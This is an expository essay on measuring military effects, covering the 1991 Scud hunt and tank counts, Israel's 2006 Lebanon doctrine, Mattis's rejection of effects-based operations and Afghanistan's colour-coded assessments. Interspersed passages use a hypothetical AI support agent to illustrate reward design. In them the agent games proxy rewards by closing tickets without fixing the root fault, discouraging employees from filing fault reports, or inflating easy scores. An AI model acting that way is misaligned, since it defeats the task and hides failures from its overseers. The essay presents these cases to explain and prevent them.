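Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, hoping to draw Israel into the war and split the coalition. The Department of Defense (1996) counts 40 missiles fired at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, one of which hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. The coalition opened with heavy attacks on fixed launch sites, but Iraq used only mobile launchers, many of which had left their bases months earlier.

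Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, including support flights and patrols that found no launcher and bombed something else. A narrower count gives about 1,460 strikes on anything connected with the missiles. Nearly half of these hit fixed sites or possible hiding places such as road culverts, about 30% hit factories and support facilities, and only about 215 were reported attacks on mobile launchers.

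Aircrews claimed about 80 mobile Scud launchers, and special forces claimed at least nine more, but Iraq probably started the war with no more than thirty-odd. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the Air Force commissioned after the war, concluded that most and possibly all of the roughly 100 launchers reported struck were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds on a sensor. The Department of Defense repeats this conclusion. *Scud War, Round Three*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attack had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

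The claims may have been honest. Even from the ground, the best decoys were indistinguishable from real launchers at more than 25 yards. In tests before the war, crews flying at night with exact coordinates could hardly find a launcher. During the war, patrolling crews saw 42 launches but managed to attack on only eight of those occasions.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when the Scud kills could not be confirmed, Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams said a "body count" of Scuds was not the only measure of effectiveness. He said the real measure was whether the coalition had hindered Iraq from firing. That measure was closer to the purpose of the Scud hunt from the start, although changing measures after a bad result invites suspicion. Iraq launched 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 over the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. Its weekly average for the whole war was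 about 35% lower than in 1988, when it fired Scuds at Iranian cities without facing a concerted air attack.

It is less certain that the hunt caused the fall in launches. The patrols gave launcher crews reason to hide and fire less often, but Iraq may also have been saving missiles. Launches rose again in the fifth week, and Iraq fired as many missiles in the last eight days as in the second week. The Pentagon's explanation could still be right, because the coalition flew most of its anti-Scud sorties in the first three weeks and the pressure may then have eased. The hunt probably suppressed some launches, but the launch figures are not enough to tell how many. The most important effect was that Israel stayed out of the war. The coalition's Patriot missiles helped with this because they appeared at the time to be shooting Scuds down.

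### Counting tanks

Before sending in ground troops, American commanders wanted to know how much bombing had weakened the Iraqi army. By 23 February, the day before the ground attack, estimates from their headquarters and from the intelligence agencies in Washington differed by a factor of three.

| Estimated losses in the Kuwait theatre | Tanks | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command | 1,688 (39%) | 1,452 (47%) |
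| DIA | 685 (16%) | 622 (20%) |
| CIA | 524 (12%) | 255 (8%) |

Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, estimated tank losses from pilots' reports and cockpit video. Its army staff knew that pilots exaggerate, so they counted each kill claimed by an A-10 attack aircraft as a third of a tank and each kill filmed by an F-111F bomber as half. Washington analysts relied mostly on satellite and reconnaissance photographs and counted only what they could plainly see. A burnt-out tank in a sand pit often looked intact from above, so their figures were closer to a minimum.

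Photographs later allowed one direct check of the claimed losses, in three armoured divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Central Command had claimed 388 tanks destroyed, and the CIA found 166. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways* reported a congressional study's finding that the claim was at least 100% too high. But Central Command had undercounted the armoured personnel carriers destroyed in the same divisions, probably because pilots had reported some of them as tanks.

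For the whole theatre, Central Command's count of 1,688 destroyed tanks was perhaps 300 too high. It had also overestimated Iraq's initial number of tanks by about 800. Subtracting 300 from 1,688 and dividing by the 3,475 tanks actually present gives 40%, almost exactly the percentage Central Command reported, because the two errors largely cancelled. Like the total body count in Vietnam, this percentage was no guide to particular units.

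Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* (2025) still defends Central Command by citing 3,700 tanks destroyed out of 4,280 (86%). That figure also covers the ground war, and a count from photographs taken on 1 March 1991 gives a lower percentage, with 2,633 tanks destroyed or abandoned out of 3,475 (76%).

General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led Central Command, had been told to invent body counts when he was a battalion commander in Vietnam. He stopped allowing percentages of destroyed equipment in his briefings and had his staff rate each division in one of three bands of fighting effectiveness. The dispute over effects led Schwarzkopf himself back to a measure of performance. According to his air commander, Charles Horner, he relied more on the number of air strikes each division had received.

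Tank losses were a doubtful measure of the bombing's effect. Armour was only fifth on the army's list of targets, and ground commanders worried more about artillery. Between 25% and 30% of the Iraqi troops in the theatre deserted during the air war, and many who stayed had decided not to fight. Prisoners described hunger, thirst and a sense of futility after weeks of bombing. Analysts could not have told from photographs whether the crew of an undamaged tank was still willing to fight.

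### Paying for an effect

Aiming at an effect can take far less work than maximising activity if the designer of a reward knows the causal links and can observe the result. Suppose forty employees in the earlier support queue report dead printers that all depend on one failed server. An agent that earns a point per closed ticket can collect forty points by restarting the printers, while an agent rewarded when the printers print has a reason to repair the server first. The agent needs information about which machines depend on which, and a test page has to confirm the result.

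The Scud hunt met neither condition. A reward for each launcher hit, judged by the aircraft's own sensors, would have trained an agent to bomb fuel trucks, which looked similar on those sensors and were easier to find. A reward for fewer launches would have avoided that problem, but the agent would have earned it in a quiet week whether its patrols had kept the launchers hidden or Iraq had decided to save its missiles. The blackout met both conditions, but a reward for shutting down the grid would still have left out the effect on the water supply unless the designer had included it.

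## Lebanon in 2006 and the American decision to drop effects-based operations

On 12 July 2006 fighters from Hezbollah, an armed Lebanese movement backed by Iran, crossed into Israel, killed three soldiers and captured two. Israel responded with 34 days of bombing and limited ground fighting, during which Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets into Israel. The war ended in a United Nations ceasefire without a clear Israeli victory. Israeli commanders had adopted a version of the effects-based planning that American airmen developed after the 1991 Gulf War, and the effect they most wanted was psychological. In 2008 an American general cited the war when he told his command to abandon the method.

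### Orders to change the enemy's mind

In April 2006 Lieutenant General Dan Halutz, the first air force officer to lead Israel's general staff, signed a new doctrine. Kober (2008), in *The Israel Defense Forces in the Second Lebanon War*, writes that it relied on accurate long-range fire and air power, with only limited ground operations, and aimed to affect the enemy's consciousness. Halutz had argued in 2001 that "victory is a matter of consciousness". Supporters of the new approach believed that precise strikes on a few critical systems could paralyse an enemy without the army having to destroy its forces or occupy its land.

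The doctrine combined American ideas about effects with Systemic Operational Design, a planning method that Brigadier General Shimon Naveh had drawn partly from architecture and French philosophy. Ron Tira, a reserve campaign planner in the Israeli air force, said that many experienced officers could not understand more than half of the doctrine's 170 pages. Orders had traditionally set out a mission, the commander's intent, the forces and their tasks, but the new headings included "opposite system rationale". A former student of Naveh's recalls on The Cove, an Australian Army website, that this abstract language appeared in written orders and plans.

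Halutz expected bombing to make Hezbollah disarm and leave southern Lebanon. The air force began by destroying most of the long-range rocket launchers in 35 minutes, and Halutz told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, "We have won the war." Within four days aircraft had attacked every target on the air force's list. Thousands of short-range rockets remained because Israeli intelligence did not know exactly where they were. The air force flew 11,897 combat sorties, more than in the 1973 war against Egypt and Syria, but Hezbollah still fired well over a hundred rockets a day on average.

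Ground troops also received orders to influence perceptions. Their raids were supposed to create a "consciousness of victory" among Israelis and a "cognitive perception of defeat" in Hezbollah. Tira said that field commanders did not know what to do when told to make the enemy "incoherent" or "chased down", and could not judge how well they were doing. According to Kober, a general who investigated one division after the war found that its commander had written of a "swarmed, multi-dimensional, simultaneous attack" at the expense of plainly stated missions.

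The battle for the town of Bint Jbeil shows why progress was hard to judge. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had given a speech there in 2000 calling Israel as weak as a spider's web. Halutz said that capturing the town had symbolic meaning but no tactical significance. On 26 July a battalion suffered heavy losses there, and that evening the army's head of operations told Israel's security cabinet that the army had failed to achieve its goals. Two days later the northern commander said that it had achieved them. Katz, in *IDF failed to strive for victory*, takes this account from the official inquiry, which found that the orders had been unclear from the start. The northern commander may have been defending his own record, but a goal such as holding the town centre would have made that harder.

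Israeli planners had already seen evidence against their theory. In an exercise two years before the war, "leverages and effects" had failed to make Hezbollah acknowledge within a few days that it was in a bad position. One lesson was that stopping the rockets would require attacking Hezbollah's capabilities rather than its consciousness. Kober reports that the army still chose only to improve the leverages and effects.

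Hezbollah had also prepared for this kind of attack. Amir Kulick, a researcher at the Israeli institute INSS, wrote in 2006 that Hezbollah had long planned for Israel to rely on precision firepower, as it had in its campaigns of 1993 and 1996. Its fighters hid rockets in villages and bunkers and built decoy bunkers where Israeli drones could see them. They also worked in small cells that needed little contact with each other. Israel had nothing like Iraq's air defence centres to attack, and Hezbollah's command system kept working throughout the war.

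### Other causes of the poor performance

Kober treats the doctrine as one of several causes. The army had other problems that would have made it struggle under any doctrine. Since 1987 its main work had been policing Palestinian areas, where soldiers learned to shelter from gunfire in local houses. In the Lebanese village of Debel, 110 reservists did the same in a single house, and Hezbollah's anti-tank missiles killed nine and wounded 31. In the Wadi Saluki valley, missiles hit 11 of the 24 tanks in one column, and none of the crews used their smoke screens. Many reserve tank crews had hardly trained for years. Troops ran short of food, water and ammunition, and commanders broke off operations to avoid casualties.

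The Winograd Commission (2008), the Israeli government's official inquiry, put much of the blame on indecision. In its view, Israel had two coherent options after 12 July: strike a short, hard blow, mainly with long-range fire, or send a large ground force to clear southern Lebanon. Political and military leaders spent weeks without choosing. The army did not prepare for a large ground operation until August, and it began one too close to the ceasefire to finish it.

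The deputy chief of staff had recommended stopping on 16 July, after the air force had done most of what it could. If Israel had accepted a limited result then, long-range fire might have looked like a reasonable choice. The Commission's English summary criticises the "baseless hope" that air power could decide the war, but does not mention effects-based operations.

These causes are hard to separate. Confidence in air power encouraged cuts to the army's budget, and the generals' assurances gave politicians a reason to put off a ground invasion. The doctrine probably deserves a substantial share of the blame, but nobody can say how much, because Israel did not try it with a well-trained army or a government that had decided when to stop.

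Nasrallah said after the war that he would not have ordered the capture of the soldiers had he known how strongly Israel would react. Kober takes this as evidence that Israel partly restored its deterrence. But Israel had also wanted Hezbollah to stop firing rockets and give up its military role, and the bombing did not persuade it to do either.

### Mattis's objections

Marine General James Mattis led US Joint Forces Command, which developed ideas and training for all the American services and had been a leading promoter of effects-based operations (EBO). In August 2008 he announced that the command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" EBO's terms and concepts. He also dropped the related techniques of operational net assessment, an attempt to build a very detailed picture of an enemy, and system-of-systems analysis, which broke the enemy down into connected political, military, economic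 and other systems.

Mattis gives his reasons in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008). He argues first that war has too many variables for anyone to predict the outcome of an action accurately. This is a much stronger objection to plans that need many predictions to come true in sequence. Planners rarely know the probabilities, but if each step has an 80% chance of working once the previous one has worked, a plan with two steps succeeds 64% of the time and a plan with five steps 33%. Taken literally, the objection would count against every plan, since even an order to seize a hill relies on a prediction.

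EBO also requires too much knowledge of the enemy. To choose a strike that will make an organisation give up, a staff needs to know how its members depend on each other and what its leaders believe. Mattis complains that this need produced a "counterproductive information appetite" in American headquarters, whereas he wanted commanders to act despite uncertainty. In Lebanon the Israelis lacked even simpler information, such as the location of the short-range rockets.

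Of Mattis's arguments against EBO, the Lebanon war most strongly supports his claim that enemies have free will and can change their behaviour once they understand a method. He calls EBO an intellectual "Maginot Line", after the French border forts that the German army went around in 1940. Better intelligence alone would not solve this problem. Even a perfect description of Hezbollah in 2000 would have been out of date by 2006, partly because Hezbollah had reorganised to withstand the attacks that Israeli planners were likely to choose.

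Mattis also objects that EBO centralises decisions. Large staffs analyse the enemy and prescribe what units should do, which leaves officers nearer the fighting with less room to act. The evidence from Lebanon is mixed. Israeli commanders did direct battles from screens in rear headquarters, but Kober attributes this to a general faith in technology.

Finally, Mattis says that EBO leads to unclear orders. He quotes Tira's complaint that the terminology was too complicated for the thousands of officers who had to use it, but Tira was criticising the whole Israeli doctrine, including the language inspired by Naveh. His complaint is good evidence that obscure orders are dangerous. However, an order can state an effect clearly, such as one telling a pilot to stop a particular air defence centre from transmitting tonight.

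Mattis also overstates the historical evidence when he says that precision fire alone proved ineffective in Iraq in 1991, Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. Kober, a critic of air power theories, credits the 1999 bombing with making Serbian society unable to carry on the war, although the Serbian army was almost unharmed. The Army study that Mattis quotes on Israel's mistakes argued that effects-based operations do not work without ground manoeuvre, but it did not condemn them altogether.

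### Closed and open systems

Mattis accepted that EBO had helped with targeting in closed systems such as power grids, road networks and railways, where planners can measure the effects. He objected to extending it to societies, leaderships and armies, which he called complex adaptive systems and others often call open systems.

In a closed system, the parts follow fixed rules. An engineer who knows how electricity flows through a grid can work out which areas will lose power when a transformer fails, and the calculation does not change how the transformer behaves. In an open system, the parts include people who notice what is happening, interpret it and respond. A planner may correctly find that an enemy's units depend on one headquarters, but attacking it gives the enemy a reason to spread the work among several.

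A system with more parts is not necessarily harder to predict. A national grid can have thousands of components and still be easier to predict than a meeting of five militia leaders. Jeffrey Hukill, a retired Air Force officer who defended EBO in Armed Forces Journal, largely agreed with its opponents on this point. He criticised system-of-systems analysis for confusing structural complexity with interactive complexity.

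Whether a system is closed or open also depends on how far ahead a planner looks. A power grid is nearly closed for the few hours after a strike, but it becomes open over several months as engineers repair it, hospitals buy generators and the government decides which cities get electricity first. In Iraq in 1991, the longer-term forecast was the one that failed.

### What Mattis kept and what he proposed

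Mattis kept several practices associated with EBO. Staffs would still study the society they were fighting in, choose targets using nodal analysis, which identifies the points on which a network depends, and periodically assess progress towards objectives. He wanted constant feedback from operations instead of what he called an "algebraic approach" to measuring effects.

For planning and command, he wanted a return to mission-type orders, in which commanders tell subordinates what to accomplish and why, and let them decide how. Under such an order, an Israeli division might have been told to clear the launch sites between the border and the Litani River to stop short-range rockets from hitting northern Israel. The division commander could have chosen the routes and timing, and changed them when Hezbollah did something unexpected. If the launch crews had moved north of the river, the commander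 would have known from the stated purpose that holding the cleared ground was no longer enough.

Mission-type orders need subordinates who can choose good methods, and in 2006 many Israeli commanders had never trained with the large formations they led. Clearer orders would have helped them, but more freedom to choose their methods might not have. The war also does not prove that a large ground operation would have stopped the rockets. The Winograd Commission found that the one Israel launched just before the ceasefire did not limit the rocket fire, although the operation had only about 60 hours to do so.

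### The Air Force's reply

Air Force officers replied that Mattis had condemned a distortion of their idea. Hukill argued that the original concept never required complete knowledge of an enemy or promised full predictability. Joint Forces Command had added the two analytical techniques to EBO over the Air Force's objections. Deptula, the Gulf War planner, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the command's staff had turned a way of thinking into a checklist with dozens of steps. Even Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general and fierce critic of EBO, agreed that Deptula had been right to make targeting officers think about systems, and that the command's version had done the most damage.

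Airmen also thought that Mattis's alternative left out the important step of defining the desired outcome and considering what it would take. *Improvisation Won't Do It* (2008), an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial, reported their view that an effects-based approach would have forced planners to do this for Iraq in 2003. The American commander had planned only for the major combat phase.

A weakness of this reply is that supporters could give it after any failure, in which case no war could count as evidence against EBO. A critic quoted in Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008) complains that supporters credit every success to EBO and call every failure "poorly done" EBO. Hukill partly answers this complaint by quoting doctrine, published before Mattis wrote, that warned about unpredictability. But he concedes that Air Force doctrine did not explain EBO well until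 2004, and joint doctrine not until 2006. Before then, people used many definitions, so Joint Forces Command had no single original version to misapply.

If air power could achieve most effects, the Air Force had a claim to more money, and the Army and Marines had reason to resist. These institutional interests explain some of the anger in the debate, but they don't show which side was right.

### What doctrine says now

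Mattis could not change joint doctrine by himself, and it kept the word "effect". Under the 2026 assessment manual, planners still work from effects, and they must test the causal hypotheses in their plans. This requirement is much closer to the feedback Mattis favoured than to the confident prediction he attacked.

The U.S. Air Force kept an "effects-based approach to operations" in its doctrine, describing it as a way of thinking that did not require any particular strategy. It has since renamed the approach, according to its *AFDP 3-0 Summary of Changes*. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1* now also lists mission command among the service's principles for using air power. Mission command lets subordinates make decisions in pursuit of the commander's intent, as Mattis had asked.

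NATO had its own "effects-based approach to operations", which focused on coordinating military action with civilian agencies. Mattis left it out of his guidance because it differed from the American method. Deptula said in 2013 that NATO planners were still using an effects-based approach in practice, and that ground commanders as well as airmen had supported it at NATO conferences.

### Stating an effect and predicting how to get it

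Commanders can accept Mattis's arguments and still state a desired effect. The purpose in a mission-type order is usually a desired effect, such as stopping rockets from falling on northern Israel. Mattis cites the Army's 2008 operations manual with approval for rejecting the mechanical parts of EBO, but the manual also describes mission orders as focusing "on the effects to achieve rather than how to achieve them" (quoted in Armed Forces Journal).

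His arguments do defeat plans that depend on predicting a long series of human responses. Halutz's plan could work only if bombing made Hezbollah's leaders feel defeated, that feeling led them to disarm, and their decision to disarm ended the rocket fire. If the leaders did not feel defeated, even accurate bombing could not bring about the later steps. The Air Force's defenders can accept this, since they say they never promised such predictions.

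Lebanon adds a further condition, that troops must be able to observe whether they have achieved their goal. "Hezbollah feels defeated" states an effect briefly and without a causal chain, but a battalion commander cannot tell when he has achieved it. A government can reasonably want to change an enemy's mind, but it should give its troops goals they can check for themselves and use periodic assessments to judge whether those goals are changing the enemy's mind.

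### When an agent's users adapt

People who are not enemies also respond to a method. Suppose the computer support agent from the earlier example handles 1,000 tickets a month, and 100 of them concern serious faults, meaning ones that stop somebody from working. Employees mark 100 tickets as urgent, 80 of which are serious. An agent trained on these records learns to deal with urgent tickets first, which is a sensible way to reduce lost working hours. Employees notice that urgent tickets get faster service. A few months later they mark 600 tickets as urgent, including all 100 serious ones, and the share of urgent tickets that are serious has fallen from 80% to about 17%.

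The agent had learned a real pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the agent acted on it. Its knowledge of which printers depend on which server would remain accurate, because repairing a printer first does not change which server it depends on. A designer can therefore rely on old records more safely for the machines than for the people who use them, and needs to keep checking the agent's effect on people after training.

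A reward for working printers resembles a mission-type order because it specifies a result and leaves the method open. But an officer can usually grasp the purpose behind an order, while an agent rewarded for a low number of fault reports may discourage employees from filing them. Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves would make it harder for the agent to suppress reports, but would also restrict it to methods the overseer can recognise as good. The company could instead test a random sample of printers each week, including those with no reported faults, so that a lack of reports would no longer count as success.

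## Afghanistan: colour-coded campaign assessments

The United States and its allies fought the Taliban in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021. A NATO command in Kabul, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), ran much of the war, and its staff had to tell generals and governments whether the campaign was succeeding. Mattis's order to drop effects-based methods made little difference there. Schroden (2011), in *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, agreed with a study that had found effects-based assessment "alive and well" in Afghanistan. Staffs collected large numbers of indicators and reduced them to one colour for each district or objective, and many of their errors came from this reduction.

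### From indicators to colours

In 2008 ISAF had no formal system for assessing the campaign. Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, describes what followed in a chapter of *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO book edited by Williams, Bexfield and colleagues. In 2009 a new Afghan Assessments Group began combining numerical measures into weighted averages, a technique common in American doctrine at the time. The group's head said, "Our metrics suck." General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in mid-2009, asked for something better. So many organisations responded that people at a NATO conference listed more than twenty assessments of the same campaign.

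ISAF Joint Command, a headquarters under ISAF, produced the District Assessment Model. Regional commands gave each district a colour by comparing it with written definitions covering security, governance and development. For the best rating, more than 70% of the population had to accept the legitimacy of the government or of local leaders who did not oppose it. Open support for the government also had to be routine, and a large majority had to be satisfied with living conditions. A definition could contain up to six such conditions. An officer who judged some to be at level 2 and others at level 4 might report a 3, although none was at level 3.

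General David Petraeus, who took over in mid-2010, had his staff rate objectives as well. They used mostly numerical measures to place each objective on a "thermograph", a scale from red to green.

### Why the averages were invalid

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, spent six weeks in Afghanistan in 2010 advising a Marine headquarters on assessment. In *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, Downes-Martin (2011) calls much of what he saw "junk arithmetic". The Naval War College (2011) published his article and Schroden's in the same issue of its journal.

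For a while, Regional Command South used a system in which assessors coded their answers to questions from one to five and the staff averaged the codes. These codes only put the answers in order. Downes-Martin compares them to officers' pay grades, which run from O-1 for a second lieutenant to O-10 for a four-star general. Pay grades can't be meaningfully added, since a major (O-4) and a captain (O-3) don't add up to a brigadier general (O-7).

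Suppose level 1 means a district's people actively support the insurgents and level 5 means they actively support the government. Region A has one district at level 1, one at level 3 and one at level 5. Region B has three districts at level 3. Both regions average 3, although the insurgents have a stronghold in A and none in B. The numbers are labels for five descriptions, so any five numbers in rising order would work just as well.

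| Numbers for the five levels | Average of region A | Average of region B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 1, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6.3 | 8 |

As the numbering changes, the regions tie, then A leads, then B leads, though no district has changed. The average would be meaningful if the steps between levels were equal, like the degrees on a thermometer. Downes-Martin also asks for a scale with a true zero, which an average does not need. Researchers who average questionnaire answers often assume roughly equal steps, but that is hard to defend when one step might be the insurgents losing a town and another a slight change of mood. Renumbering does not change which level is the median, but the median is level 3 in both regions, so it hides the stronghold too. A staff could instead report how many districts are at each level.

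The same problem arose within districts. The five levels came from a model that divided a population into five groups, from active supporters of the government to active supporters of the insurgency. Staffs turned these groups into a scale and gave each district a single position on it. One staff proposed rating a district "on the fence" if it was split evenly between active supporters of the two sides, the same rating as a district where everyone was neutral.

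Regional headquarters also seemed to average colours. They gave security, governance and development a colour each, and the overall colour matched the average point on the chart. Downes-Martin watched briefers struggle to explain what the overall colour meant in military terms. Schroden adds that the Army framework many staffs copied put subjective weights on measures in different units and treated all actions as independent. But the effect of a new road may depend on whether a district has police, helping them if it does and the insurgents if it does not.

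Many of the indicators came from polls, whose claimed margin of error was about 10 percentage points in a single district. Downes-Martin says a figure had to change by about 20 points before a staff could claim a trend. The usual rule for two independent polls gives a lower threshold of about 14 points (10 × √2), but fraud and intimidation probably made the real margin larger. Most of the assessments he saw ignored the margin. One dashboard had boxes for "improving", "static" and "declining" but none for "unknown". The officer in charge told him this was because the military does not like to admit that it does not know.

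Even with correct arithmetic, the staffs would have had no way to forecast success. They needed a numerical theory tested against earlier insurgencies, but few of those had left enough data, and none of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts had reached an outcome yet. Downes-Martin likens the staffs to Robert Norton, a gunner who published a book on artillery in 1628, before Newton. Norton could measure the powder, the ball and the angle of the barrel, but he had no equation for where the shot would land and had to use his judgment. Downes-Martin accepts measures of performance as substitutes for measures of effect in small fights, where the link between them is well known and the result follows within days at most.

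Ben Connable, an analyst at the research organisation RAND and a former Marine intelligence officer, told senior officers that the coloured map was misleading. In *Embracing the fog of war*, Connable (2012) criticises relying on aggregated numbers more generally and proposes "contextual assessment", which interprets information in its local setting. A fall in attacks may mean that the insurgents have left a valley or that they control it, and nobody can tell which once the valley's figures are combined with those from thirty others.

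### Good news and invented data

Downes-Martin found an institutional drive to produce "good-news stories", both to answer bad press and to show progress in time for political deadlines. One higher headquarters asked a regional command for good news to counter reports of failure. Nobody had established how the colours related to the Afghan government's chances of holding a district, so leaders could use them to argue either way.

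The amount of data made it easy to choose measures that suited a message. Mark Stout writes in War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?* that in 2009 somebody offered a researcher a drive containing 47 terabytes of figures on the war. Stout thinks that with so much data anyone could make a convincing case for almost anything. Some staffs also left out hard-to-collect measures without telling their commanders, who therefore did not know what the assessment was missing.

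Units in the field had to supply many of these figures. The head of planning at a civilian partner organisation told Downes-Martin that he made up any figures he did not have. When a colonel asked troops whether they collected all the figures or invented some, they shuffled their feet and one replied, "Is this a trick question, sir?" These are anecdotes from a short visit, so they do not show how common invention was. They do suggest that the motive was overwork rather than the career pressure behind Vietnam's body counts. An overworked officer invents plausible numbers rather than impressive ones, and these may look steady even when conditions outside the base change.

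Civilian leaders who distrusted the assessments asked for more "objective" measures, which gave units more forms to fill in. Zvijac (2012) writes in *An Alternative Approach for Operational Assessment* that "too many metrics are as unhelpful as none". In September 2010, Regional Command South cut its list to 17 indicators that fed 11 broader measures.

### The strength of the Afghan forces

The allies planned to hand the war over to the Afghan army and police, so the size of those forces became an important sign of progress. Downes-Martin saw one assessment that described the police as "nearly 100 percent filled". The underlying figures showed too many patrolmen and far too few officers and sergeants. For example, a force with posts for 800 patrolmen and 200 leaders would count as 100 percent filled if it had 900 patrolmen and 100 leaders, even though half of its leadership posts would be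 empty.

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to audit American spending. In one of its last quarterly reports, SIGAR (2025) recalled having exposed "ghost" soldiers and police, names on the rolls with nobody serving under them.

In July 2021 President Joe Biden said that the Afghan government had 300,000 troops against about 75,000 Taliban. The Taliban entered Kabul less than six weeks later. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) puts American funding for the Afghan security forces at nearly $90 billion and concludes that they collapsed quickly without a sustained American military presence. It also finds that American agencies rarely monitored their programmes enough to understand what the programmes achieved.

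The number of trained troops was a measure of performance for the people who recruited and taught them, but it could not show whether those troops would fight on their own. In 2011, Downes-Martin had proposed that every regional assessment estimate how likely the desired conditions were to last if the Afghan government took full control on a given date. Even a headcount without ghost soldiers could not provide that estimate, because it was taken while the Americans were still there to help.

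Other published figures were less reassuring. Gene Aloise, SIGAR's last head, told reporters that its quarterly reports had shown more and more districts falling to the Taliban and that "you could predict the future" from them, according to Defense One (2025). Aloise was defending his own office in hindsight, but American officials did have those reports. Several former senior officials told SIGAR that the United States might never have been able to achieve its goals in Afghanistan. If they are right, better measures might have ended the effort sooner but would not have saved the Afghan government.

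### Written assessments and defined standards

Downes-Martin wanted staffs to begin by writing down how each objective was supposed to lead to the end state. They would ask why the objective mattered, then why that answer mattered, and so on until they reached the end state. They would then use this written account to decide what information they needed. If good governance depended on the government's tax base, for example, they would look at revenue, money officials skimmed off and taxes people avoided. Bernard Fall had used tax rolls in a similar way in Vietnam.

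Troops would receive the topic and the reason for it, and would describe in their patrol reports what they saw. One team would then argue that the region would remain stable after the handover, another that it would not, and a senior assessor would decide between them. Schroden wanted to stop assessments until the military had fixed its doctrine and training. He noted that analysts were busy writing assessments when they could have been studying what allied forces were doing, so staffs could seldom connect a change in a district with anything the allies had done.

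Zvijac doubted that a fixed end state was a useful guide, because political aims and enemies change during a war. He proposed judging progress partly by whether a force was gaining information and options. This could help a commander decide what to do next, but a force could gain information and options while the country became more dangerous.

Written assessments have weaknesses too. Writers can easily slant them if there is no common standard, and new units may start from a different baseline. Schroden describes a "saw tooth" pattern in which an arriving unit reports that conditions are worse than its predecessor claimed, then reports steady improvement until it leaves.

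General John Allen, who took command in 2011, asked for a new assessment system, and Schroden helped to design it. From January 2012, the commands under ISAF rated progress on the campaign plan's eight essential tasks. They could rate each task in four categories: security, governance, social and economic conditions, and relations with other countries. Each category had five levels defined by written standards, most of which contained a single condition. For a sample task of securing an area, level 2 for security meant "partially secured but with significant risk of reversion". Commands had to explain their ratings and could skip categories they felt unable to judge.

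The Afghan Assessments Group read the explanations and chose the standard that best fitted them as a whole, without calculating an average. It showed that standard's wording next to each command's own rating so commanders could see where they disagreed. ISAF's staff also wrote answers to seven strategic questions, with enough evidence for a reader to reach roughly the same conclusions.

The new system's chart partly reintroduced the old problem. The group plotted the four ratings on four axes, joined the points and shaded the shape inside. Schroden writes in his chapter in Williams and colleagues that more shaded area is better, but the area also depends on which axes are next to each other. Two ratings of 5 and two of 1 give an area of 18 if the 5s are on neighbouring axes and 10 if they are on opposite ones. Schroden is right that nobody did calculations with the ratings, but a commander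 comparing two shapes by eye is doing something close to it.

### Whether the new system worked

Schroden calls the 2012 system a "best practice" for assessing counterinsurgency and credits it with getting commanders to discuss their differences and the main obstacles to success. In the first round, the staff identified eleven issues that posed a high or extremely high risk to NATO's core goal, and the chief of staff selected five for the commanders' conference. Identifying specific issues this way seems more useful than a colour that a briefer could not explain. But Schroden was judging a system he had helped build, and Downes-Martin and Connable had spent several weeks with the group in January 2012 reviewing it. ISAF was also still assessing its own campaign.

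Comparing the staff's forecasts with later events would be a better test. For each strategic question, the staff had to say whether they expected progress, setbacks or no change over the next six months. ISAF kept the questions secret, which makes the comparison difficult for outsiders. The collapse of 2021 is not a fair test either, since it came nine years later, under different commanders. The 2026 American manual warns against combining rating scores, which suggests that the critics persuaded the people who write doctrine. Whether written assessments lead to better decisions remains largely a matter of professional opinion.

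### Turning ratings into a reward

ISAF could stop averaging its ratings, but the designer of an AI agent usually cannot. Suppose a grader rates each of the support agent's repairs on a five-level scale. One policy produces equal numbers of repairs at levels 1, 3 and 5, and another always produces level 3. These policies have the same averages as regions A and B in the table, so the numbers assigned to the levels determine which policy the agent learns. Badly chosen numbers, which may mislead a general when used in an assessment, can train an agent to botch one repair in three when used as a reward.

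The designer can choose better numbers by deciding which trade-offs are acceptable. If four excellent repairs would make up for one botched one, an ordinary repair could earn 0, an excellent one 1 and a botched one −4. The uneven policy then averages −1 and the steady one 0, so training favours the steady one. Measuring working hours lost is simpler where it is possible, because hours lost on different days can be added together.

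Adding up different kinds of measure is harder. If the reward combines scores for repairs, speed and politeness, the agent can make up for worse repairs with faster replies, and will tend to if speed is easier to improve. The total could then rise while more printers stopped working, even if every score was accurate. The designer can prevent the worst of this by giving no reward unless the printer produces a test page, and by recording each score separately so that a fall in one remains visible. Above that minimum, the designer still has to decide how to weigh speed against reliability, and each extra measure gives the agent another score to inflate.

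## The 2026 war on Iran: targets struck and objectives met

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Arab states on the Persian Gulf. Its attacks on merchant ships nearly stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 7 April, and the next day American officials said they had achieved every objective. They had published figures for sorties, targets, damage and Iranian attacks, which can be compared with the government's stated aims for the war.

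### Targets, strikes and munitions

A munition is a single bomb or missile. A strike is an attack that may release several munitions, and a target is a thing or place that may take several strikes to hit. If two aircraft separately drop four bombs each on one radar site, an air force can report one target, two strikes or eight munitions. The monitoring group Airwars explains in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that no standard ratio converts one count into another.

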